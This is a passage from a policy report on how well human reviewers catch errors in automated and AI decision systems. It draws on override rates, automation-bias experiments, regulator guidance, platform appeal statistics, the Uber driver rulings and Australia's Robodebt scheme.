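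The Polish figures are harder to defend. Counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of them had changed at least one. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. AlgorithmWatch's *Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% concluded that it should change.

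Fear of scrutiny helps explain why people who disliked the tool left its outputs unchanged. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes a counsellor who recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and staff would have to explain themselves.

Yet the counsellors had more influence than the log shows, because they chose which answers to enter. The form did not list homelessness among the reasons a person could not find work. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that they ticked "too much competition" when the main problem was the lack of an address. Another strategy was to ensure that a homeless person got the lowest profile whatever the score. These decisions shaped the output before anyone could override it, and the software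 recorded them as ordinary data entry.

### How to read a low override rate

An override rate combines three things: how often the system is wrong, how often overseers catch its errors and how often they "correct" outputs that were right. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those that overseers change and *f* the share of correct outputs they change by mistake, then:

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

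Suppose that overseers never override a correct output, so *f* is zero. If a system is wrong 3% of the time and overseers catch every error, the override rate is 3%. The rate is also 3% if the system is wrong 20% of the time and overseers catch only 15% of its errors, but then 17 errors get through in every 100 outputs.

Overseers cannot have corrected more outputs than they changed, so a low rate of changes limits how much good they can have done at the approval stage. If we assume for illustration that 5% of the Polish profiles were wrong, changing 0.58% of them fixed at most about 12% of the errors. The limit is higher for VioGén, where officers changed about 5% of scores, but they could only correct scores that were too low.

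To find out whether agreement is justified, a deployer needs a human judgment to compare with the system's. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) explains that Durham required custody officers to record their own forecast whenever they used HART. Researchers then followed suspects for two years. HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%, according to Thompson, so an officer who always deferred to the tool would have been about as accurate overall.

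Overall accuracy counts all errors equally, but HART's designers wanted above all to avoid rating someone as low risk who then committed a serious offence. *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016), a validation study on earlier cases, reported a 2% rate for that error. Avoiding it required a more cautious model, which put more people in the high-risk group. An officer who knew this had good reason to check high-risk forecasts most closely, but a single override rate for all three risk groups would not show whether anyone did.

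### Approval only for refusals

Some rules save staff time by requiring a person's approval only for outcomes that hurt the applicant. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, health insurers' AI tools can approve care by themselves but cannot deny, delay or modify it on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make those decisions.

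Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, uses a similar split in a pilot called WISeR, which began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for certain services before Medicare agrees to pay, but only a clinician may refuse a request. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, so they have a financial interest in refusals even though they also organise the human review.

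Both schemes require human review where a mistake would harm the patient most, and let straightforward approvals through without it. But Cigna's doctors also signed every denial, and requiring a qualified person to decide does little unless that person opens the file.

It can also be hard to tell which output is adverse. In VioGén, the dangerous mistake is a low score, which seems favourable but leads to less police work. If officers had to approve only high scores, they would check the women who were about to get protection and miss those who were not. Requiring approval only for refusals suits insurance claims because the applicant wants the claim accepted. For risk scores, lawmakers first have to work out whom each kind of error harms.

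Dutch public bodies face this problem when they use software to choose whom to investigate. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that these bodies may select people automatically without a specific law if they have dealt with the risk of discrimination and a person then makes a meaningful assessment. In a letter the following August, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) specified that significant consequences may begin only after that assessment, and that the selection itself must not automatically have other significant effects.

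The response from the Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) lists the regulator's concerns about the administration's selection tools. One was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the administration could not yet demonstrate that it did. For a regulator, these two problems are nearly equivalent, because if the only record of a review is a name and a time, nobody can tell whether the reviewer assessed the case carefully or just clicked.

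Another drawback of reviewing only the people the system selected is that every file arrives already under suspicion. The regulator's consultation document suggests mixing in randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, so that assessors cannot assume the algorithm was right. This also lets the deployer estimate what the system misses.

### Does a second reviewer help?

Two reviewers miss far fewer errors than one if their mistakes are independent. For example, if each misses 30% of errors, only 9% get past both. If the second reviewer always follows the first, 30% still get past, and the deployer pays for two reviews. Real pairs fall somewhere in between, depending on what the second reviewer sees.

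A reviewer who opens a file already marked "confirmed" is unlikely to assess it afresh. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns of anchoring, the tendency to judge everything else against the first information seen. Its warning is about algorithms' outputs, but a colleague's verdict could easily have the same effect, particularly if the colleague is more senior.

Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, ProPublica found. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although documenting one requires a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor examined his medical record and concluded that the test had been necessary. Only the outside reviewer changed the result, but one case cannot establish how often second reviewers merely repeat the first decision.

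Double review is more reliable when the first verdict stays hidden until the second reviewer has recorded their own, and disagreements go to a third person. The AI Act requires something similar for biometric matches, which two people must verify separately. Reviewing every decision twice is expensive, so a deployer might do it only for irreversible decisions and a random sample of the rest.

A second person can also help by checking something different. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a "team in the loop", in which people who know the subject work alongside colleagues who know how to evaluate the algorithm. Each is likely to miss problems the other would catch. For example, a doctor may notice that a refusal makes no clinical sense, and a data specialist may notice that the system has misread a field in hundreds of files.

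### Tests of meaningful involvement

The Dutch consultation document of March 2025 turns the European guidelines on meaningful involvement into practical questions for deployers, grouped under people, technology and design, process, and governance. It is explicitly not a checklist, because some questions will not fit every process.

The questions about information concern whether the overseer can consider facts that the algorithm lacks. In one example, software flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the assessor sees that the employee had a dental appointment that day. If assessors have no discretion to weigh such facts, the decision may still count as solely automated.

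The document sets no minimum time per case, because the right amount depends on the decision. Instead, it includes questions about how many cases each assessor handles per day and whether there are targets. Its questions about authority cover how often assessors overrule the algorithm and what happens to them when they do. The Polish counsellors had the formal power to overrule the algorithm but would have failed on the questions about authority.

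Several of the regulator's suggestions would also help explain a low override rate. It treats the rate as a starting point for further investigation and recommends "mystery shopping", in which the deployer plants misleading data or wrong outputs to see whether assessors notice. This estimates *d*, the share of errors they catch. Asking assessors to decide some cases before they see the algorithm's output shows how far their decisions differ from it when it hasn't influenced them. Complaints and objections also provide evidence, but only from people who know enough to object.

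The regulator warns that such monitoring may make assessors less willing to question the algorithm if they feel watched. This is consistent with what happened in Poland, where changes were logged. Examining approvals as closely as overrides would help, because agreeing with the system would no longer be the safe choice.

Respondents to the consultation asked for clearer definitions, more practical examples and an explanation of the guidance's legal status, according to the regulator's summary, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). The final version, published in July 2025, kept override rates among the measures to monitor, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

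The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, proposes a more demanding standard. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which disclaims any legal interpretation, treats oversight as meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, deployers should presume that the system is operating autonomously and add effective oversight. Time per case and formal authority cannot show whether an overseer meets that standard, so the deployer has to compare the decisions people make with the system against those the people and the system would each have made alone.

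## How many of the AI's errors do human reviewers catch?

Expert reviewers caught about a third of the errors hidden among an AI system's outputs in one recent experiment and 44% in another. These figures don't count the new errors reviewers make when they override correct outputs.

### Too much trust and too little

A radiologist with automation bias may report a tumour that the software marked by mistake, or overlook one that it failed to mark. The European Data Protection Supervisor links this bias to people's trust in a system's apparent expertise, especially when the data are so specialised that they feel unqualified to object. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more to AI as its outputs get harder to verify independently.

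The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject correct outputs. The same person can show both, accepting a wrong refusal in one case and overriding a sound approval in another. Warning reviewers that the system makes mistakes may reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion.

### Hits, false alarms and rare errors

Signal detection theory measures how often reviewers miss wrong outputs and how often they flag correct ones. The hit rate, *d* in the override-rate formula, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags. As before, *e* is the share of all outputs that are wrong.

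Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer who flags 70% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones catches 14 errors and overturns 98 correct outputs. Only one override in eight is right. In general:

share of overrides that are right = (*e* × *d*) ÷ (*e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*)

When errors are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than caught errors, because correct outputs far outnumber wrong ones. For half of this reviewer's overrides to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.4%.

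If each mistaken override leads to a wrong decision, the review raises the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 104 (six missed errors and 98 new ones). The review is still worthwhile if missing an error does more than seven times as much harm as overturning a correct output. That may be true when a missed error means a missed tumour and a mistaken override means an unnecessary scan. The deployer can also reduce the harm from false alarms by sending flagged cases to a second person instead of reversing them at once.

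The theory also separates a reviewer's ability to tell right from wrong outputs from their readiness to object. In the standard model, sensitivity is *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The invented reviewer has a sensitivity of about 1.8. If a manager tells this reviewer to be more trusting or more suspicious, sensitivity stays the same but the results change:

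| Reviewer's attitude | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Errors caught, of 20 | Correct outputs overturned, of 980 | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More trusting | 2% | 40% | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| Original | 10% | 70% | 14 | 98 | 12.5% |
| More suspicious | 30% | 90% | 18 | 294 | 6% |

Exhortation therefore trades one kind of mistake for the other. To reduce both, the reviewer needs better evidence, more skill or more time.

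Rare errors also affect what reviewers expect, since someone who has just seen 200 correct outputs has good reason to expect another. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight matters most in rare events and in situations that demand deep familiarity and skill, and that automation leaves people least prepared for these cases.

### Radiologists with a misleading assistant

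In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The researchers supplied a suggested grade for each image, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

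Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Even the most experienced group therefore caught fewer than half of the AI's errors. The drop in accuracy somewhat overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because correct ones may have raised the scores on the other images.

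In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans from 20 cases both with and without AI. In some cases, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings of these cases as unremarkable without AI, but only seven of 30 when they saw the false mark. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times.

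In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the more senior of the 20 trainee radiologists were also better at resisting wrong AI outputs, though all of them judged written case descriptions, not images. The samples are small, but the pattern is a problem for deployers because the people best able to resist a wrong output are the most expensive to employ and developed that ability by working without AI.

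### Doctors and teachers checking a language model

Newer experiments test whether reviewers catch errors in text written by a language model, which can be wrong in more ways than a grade on a scale. In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians could edit each reply before sending it in the simulation. According to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMED Project's summary of the study, the physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, and only one addressed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy. The medical reference service epocrates reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited.

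Some of the errors were omissions, which are harder to spot because nothing in the text itself is wrong. AI checkers also struggle to spot them. The best method in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) caught 36.9% of clinical notes with something missing and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones. It listed the facts each note should contain, then looked for each fact. A human reviewer could do the same, though it would take much longer than reading the draft.

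*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both hits and false alarms. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, first alone and then with an AI system's scores and reasons. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and 26 of these planted errors were suitable for analysis. The experts caught 44% of them and objected to 10% of the correct scores. Their false-alarm rate was the same as the invented reviewer's, but their hit rate was much lower, giving a sensitivity of about 1.1.

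In the study by Dong and colleagues, experts missed more than half of the AI's errors, even though the researchers had kept only errors that someone could verify from the video itself and had told participants to "verify, don't copy". Dong and colleagues stress that the experts used the AI critically, and the experts did object to wrong scores more than four times as often as to correct ones.

The AI's unaltered advice also seemed to help the experts, whose average scoring error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. However, the person who set the reference scores had seen the AI's comments, which may have made the improvement look larger than it was.

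### Hiring and lending

In hiring, an overseer has to notice unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested this in summer 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the design.

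The "applicants" were 528 real people who had earlier added up numbers in a timed task and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair, based on gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had performed well. About a third of them decided alone, another third had advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest had advice from a "fair" AI that did not. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

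The warning made no visible difference, as participants were equally likely to follow either AI. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

Even weak reliance on the AI changed who was chosen. Professionals deciding alone favoured women. Those using the fair AI showed no such preference, and those using the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women. Bias over nationality persisted with the fair AI, partly because participants overrode it in favour of the kinds of people they already preferred. The Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate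 it.

In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. Few real overseers get that feedback, because nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done.

### When adding a human makes the result worse

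*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single experiment. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%. Their explanation is that people who are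 good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

Nearly all of these experiments predate the current language models, so they are outdated as a guide to what AI can do, as are the Joint Research Centre's models, which learned from 528 people. But the dependence on relative skill probably matters more today, because as AI overtakes people at more tasks, more reviewers are in the position of the hotel-review participants. If a deployer wants a person to catch rare, severe errors, average accuracy is the wrong measure, but the deployer then has to show that the person catches them.

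### What laboratory tasks leave out

The AI's suggestions were wrong far more often in these experiments than most deployers would tolerate, at 12 in 40 for the mammograms and four in 18 for the patient messages. At an error rate of 30%, three in four of the hypothetical reviewer's overrides would be right, compared with one in eight at 2%. A reviewer who looked careful in an experiment would therefore seem obstructive at work. Frequent errors may also keep participants more alert than they would be in their normal work.

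Radiology researchers have a similar concern about how often disease occurs in test images. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examines how readers respond to high cancer prevalence, using a set in which half the mammograms came from women with cancer, whereas nearly all women in real screening are healthy.

Participants also have no manager asking about overrides and no queue of claimants, and usually nobody suffers if they are wrong. This could bias the results in either direction. A radiologist who might miss a real patient's cancer may check more carefully than one in a simulation, while a caseworker with a daily target may check less carefully. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, partly because the radiologists were responding to a simulated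 product. Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable than the absolute rates.

### Can anyone do this job?

Oversight policies assume that a person will recognise a bad output, judge the case better than the system did and override the system only where that helps. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green drew on earlier evidence to argue that people cannot reliably do this, so a rule requiring human oversight can make a flawed system look safe and make it easier to adopt.

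Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* had identified the underlying difficulty decades earlier, in a passage that EDPS quotes. It argued that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task", since the operator is asked to check that an automatic system is working when the system was installed because it does the job better than the operator.

The usual response to low detection rates is that organisations have designed the oversight badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls the overseer's work design an overlooked but critical part of the problem. The EDPS adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues: the operator needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing the risks. If any of these is missing, a low detection rate does not show how many errors people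 could catch under better conditions.

EDPS's 2025 analysis largely lists cases in which organisations took such conditions for granted. One flawed assumption is that operators know what to do. In the Basque Country, police and judges reportedly lacked the training to interpret a tool that predicts severe partner violence, and sometimes followed its recommendations uncritically. Another is that operators will be motivated to intervene. Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated welfare debt notices, could in theory override the notices, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

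A third assumption is that reviewers will make up for a weak system. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases, and its providers relied on oncologists to catch these errors. Many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it.

Green could cite these cases as evidence of what happens when governments mandate oversight, and the defenders could reply that each had an avoidable cause. Bird classification shows that people can improve on a machine, so the strongest version of Green's claim is too sweeping. But "better design" is an adequate answer only if specific design changes are known to work.

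### Which remedies have worked?

The best recent evidence in favour of design comes from a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 72 physicians received six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians formed a control group and saw only the advice. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of three different language models' judgments.

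Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small. The trial cannot show which of the two cues helped. The traffic light would also help little with an error that all the models share, and a false green light might make matters worse.

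This result seems to conflict with that of Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that showing an AI's confidence had no significant effect. The results possibly differ because most systems in the older experiments reported confidence in their own answers, whereas Qazi and colleagues used a second opinion from other models. A system that cannot detect its own error may report high confidence in a wrong answer, but another system might give a different answer.

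Explanations have a weaker record. They also made no significant difference in the pooled experiments, and they can make decisions worse. EDPS describes a 2021 study in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. Their accuracy fell when they received wrong recommendations with simple explanations. This may be because a simple explanation makes a recommendation look already checked.

Organisations try training first, but the evidence suggests it is not enough alone. All the physicians in the 2026 trial had received AI training, yet the extra cues still improved their scores. Warnings have not been much more effective. The hiring professionals knew that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, and the teaching experts knew that their assistant could be wrong. Neither experiment included a group without the warning, so it may have helped a little. Still, Article 14's requirement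 that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias looks like a weak safeguard, because a reviewer can be aware of the bias and still not know which output is wrong.

Making reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's output is meant to prevent anchoring. The teaching experts worked this way and still missed 56% of the planted errors. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the AI's scores from the start, so it does not show how much the first, independent judgment helped. Judging first also takes nearly as much time as deciding without AI, which for many deployers would remove the reason for using it.

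The case for workload limits and regular planted errors rests more on reasoning than on trials. EDPS cites aviation research in which time pressure worsened automation bias. But none of the individual experiments described here varied the number of cases per reviewer, so they don't show where a limit should lie. The researchers used planted errors to measure detection, not to improve it. Knowing that some outputs are fake might keep reviewers alert, or it might just make them more suspicious, so that they catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

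On this evidence, the defenders are right that design affects performance, but Green's doubts apply to any deployer that cannot show its own design works. Walter (2023) similarly argued, in a policy brief on the AI Act, for human monitors only where they are proven to prevent harm in the case at hand.

### Checklists and tests

EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns many of these remedies into questions for EU institutions. It covers training on known failures, confidence scores, maximum workloads per shift, breaks after demanding decisions and occasional tests of how operators decide without the system. It also recommends that operators have the authority to stop the whole system without fear of reprisal. EDPS says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until it is fixed.

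The document is a self-assessment tool, not a test of legal compliance. Most of its items describe oversight arrangements, so an institution could tick nearly every item even if its reviewers missed most errors. A few items concern results, and in these the EDPS suggests tracking the error detection rate, auditing a sample of decision logs (10%, for example), and injecting artificial anomalies to measure how quickly and accurately operators respond.

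In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways for regulators to assess oversight: checklists and empirical tests. With a checklist, an auditor can cheaply confirm that there is a stop button and that the overseer attended a course, but neither fact shows that oversight reduces risk. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly. This needs specialist staff, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with an empirical test where the checklist leaves doubt.

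Other proposals also call for human oversight to be tested. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control and calls for direct evidence of its timing, effectiveness and failure modes. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, argues that such tests should be compulsory.

Testing reviewers without planting errors is hard because it takes so many cases. To estimate a hit rate of about 70% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, a deployer needs roughly 80 wrong outputs. If 2% of outputs are wrong, that means about 4,000 ordinary cases, and somebody would have to examine all of them more thoroughly than the reviewers did to find out which were wrong. Planting 80 errors is quicker, but the deployer has to remove them before they affect anyone.

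Planted errors give a good estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch only if they resemble real ones. A benefits agency that plants absurd incomes will learn whether its caseworkers notice those, but not whether they would notice a plausible mix-up between two people with the same name. Langer and colleagues point out that when the dispute is about fairness, there may be no agreed right answer to score against. The results also go out of date, because an update can replace familiar errors with unfamiliar ones. This is why EDPS wants institutions to re-evaluate their oversight procedures whenever they update the system.

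## Does review after the decision put wrong decisions right?

Review after the decision corrects many errors, but mostly for people who object, and they may live with the error for months before it is corrected. Online platforms in the EU have reversed nearly 50 million of their own decisions on appeal. In Australia, an unlawful welfare debt scheme kept running for years while a tribunal repeatedly ruled against its method in individual cases.

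### Contests and audits

Review after the decision takes two forms. In a contest, a person challenges a decision about them. In an audit, the organisation checks a sample of past decisions for faults, whether or not anyone has complained.

A contest starts with a notice telling the person what the system decided. The person objects and supplies facts that the system lacked. In the housing example, the tenant might send a letter from their only employer to show that the second salary belongs to someone else. A reviewer compares the objection with the file and upholds or reverses the refusal. If the tenant wins, the agency still has to pay the arrears. This puts one case right, but the software that confused two people with the same name is still running and will refuse the next such tenant too.

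An audit starts with a list of all the decisions from some period. The organisation draws a sample, has someone decide those cases afresh, and traces any differences to a cause, such as the faulty name matching. Then it changes the system, which helps future claimants. Past claimants benefit only if the organisation also searches its records for everyone the fault affected and reopens their cases.

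To estimate an error rate of about 2% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs a random sample of roughly 750 decisions, even if the agency has made millions. But a sample that size has only about a 7% chance of including a fault that affects one decision in 10,000. Complaints can reveal faults that audits miss, because the person affected may notice at once. Audits can also find errors that nobody has a reason to report, such as benefits granted to people who do not qualify.

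Lazcoz and de Hert found two purposes for human intervention in the preparatory work for the EU's 1995 data protection directive. It was meant to let people contest decisions that affect them and to keep organisations responsible for how they process data. Challenges to decisions serve the first purpose, and audits mainly serve the second. The right to human intervention in Article 22 of the GDPR helps only with challenges, because someone has to ask for it.

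### Appeals against online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, has produced the largest body of figures on disputed decisions. It lets users challenge decisions to remove their content, suspend their accounts or make their posts less visible. Under Article 20, users can complain to the platform itself. The platform may automate the first decision but must involve suitably qualified staff in handling complaints. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) questions whether human review this late can correct errors or prevent harm, since the automated removal has already taken effect.

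According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million content moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them.

Users can also go to an independent dispute body under Article 21. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases.

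Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes how one such body works. The user fills in a free online form, and the centre checks that the dispute is within its remit and asks the platform for the content. Reviewers then judge whether the decision was consistent with the platform's own policies. A decision that correctly applies a harsh rule will therefore usually stand. The centre's decisions took 65 days on average between April 2025 and March 2026. They are not binding, and platforms do not consistently report whether they have carried them out.

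If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. It did so 7,378 times, in 72% of its decisions. The problem was worst for suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but could examine the content in fewer than 150. YouTube told Courthouse News that it had withheld user data because the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, though it has since begun to send some content. Nobody reviews the case before a default decision, and the account may well stay closed despite the ruling.

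### Why reversal rates are not error rates

Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases whose content it reviewed. This figure can't be generalised to all platform decisions, because people choose which decisions to contest. Someone who knows they broke the rules is less likely to appeal than someone who is sure they did not.

The reversal rate depends on how many wrong and right decisions people contest. Let *e* be the share of all decisions that are wrong, as before, *a* the share of wrong decisions that people contest and *b* the share of right decisions that they contest. If reviewers make no mistakes, then:

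reversal rate = (*e* × *a*) ÷ (*e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *b*)

Two invented systems, each making 100,000 decisions, show how little the result reveals about *e*:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong decisions contested | 200 (10%) | 2,000 (10%) |
| Right decisions contested | 196 (0.2%) | 2,000 (2.5%) |
| Reversal rate | 51% | 50% |
| Wrong decisions left standing | 1,800 | 18,000 |

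System B makes ten times as many errors as the other system, but their reversal rates are almost the same. System B's users might contest more of the right decisions because its form is easier to fill in. A regulator who compared the two by reversal rate would rank the system with fewer errors slightly lower.

The overall reversal rate also depends on the mix of disputes. The centre overturned 63% of reviewed decisions to leave content up, 52% of decisions to remove it and 35% of account suspensions. Nearly half of the cases it reviewed concerned alleged hate speech that a platform had left up, and it overturned 70% of those decisions. Without those cases, the overall rate falls from 59% to 48%. Counting the default decisions as reversals raises the 59% to 88%, although nobody had found an error in those cases.

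Reviewers also make mistakes, so some reversals replace a right decision with a wrong one. If most reversals are sound, their number is a minimum for the errors the system made. The total could be higher by an unknown amount, because nobody has examined the decisions that people accepted, overlooked or gave up on. Estimating the total requires reviewing a random sample of all decisions, contested or not.

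### What a contest needs

People must know about a decision before they can challenge it. A suspended account is obvious, but a platform can make a post less visible without the author noticing. Even people who know about a decision may not know they can challenge it. When it published its first report, the Appeals Centre criticised platforms for their weak efforts to tell users about their rights, according to MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025).

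The person must then understand the reasons well enough to answer them, and have the time, money and evidence to object. Finally, the case must reach a reviewer who has the file and the power to reverse the decision.

Review corrects a wrong decision only when all these conditions are met. Suppose 80% of people with a wrong decision learn of it, 70% of those understand the reasons, half of those object, and reviewers reverse 60% of the wrong decisions they see. The process then corrects only about 17% of the errors (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6). In this example, even a perfect reviewer would raise the figure only to 28%, because the other 72% of errors never reach review.

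### The drivers who asked why

Court cases against two ride-hailing companies, Uber and Ola, show how hard it can be to get reasons for a decision. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of drivers in three linked judgments. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, reports that the court treated several processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices and fraud scores, and deactivating accounts over suspected fraud.

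According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the deactivation case, Uber sent four drivers messages saying that it had closed their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. Three of the messages gave no details of what the driver had done. Uber argued that software only raised the suspicion and that two members of its risk team then decided, under protocols that required them to consider other facts.

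The court accepted this for one driver, whom Uber had interviewed before closing the account. For the other three, Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had asked the drivers for their side. The court found that these reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer. The three decisions therefore counted in law as solely automated.

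The court also rejected the companies' argument that trade secrets let them withhold how their fraud detection worked. It ordered Uber to tell drivers which factors had counted and roughly how much, so that they could reasonably challenge the decisions, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the drivers' union that brought the case. Six months later, a lower court found that Uber had not complied for two of the drivers. Uber had sent more information about its human review but none about the automated part of the decision. The penalties had reached €584,000 and were growing by €4,000 a day.

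A union, a campaign group and specialist lawyers supported these drivers. A driver acting alone would probably have stopped much earlier, and hardly anyone would go to court over a single fare. Group claims can spread the cost. The foundation WIE International, for example, is bringing a collective action in the Netherlands over how Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides.

### Robodebt and the burden of proof

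Australia's Robodebt scheme used automation but not AI. From 2015, it compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with tax records to find people who had earned more than they reported. The tax records typically gave income for a longer period, such as a year, while benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. The scheme used income averaging, which spreads the recorded income evenly across the period and so assumes that people earn the same amount every fortnight.

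Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost their job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging spreads the money over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 while claiming. The error is most likely for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

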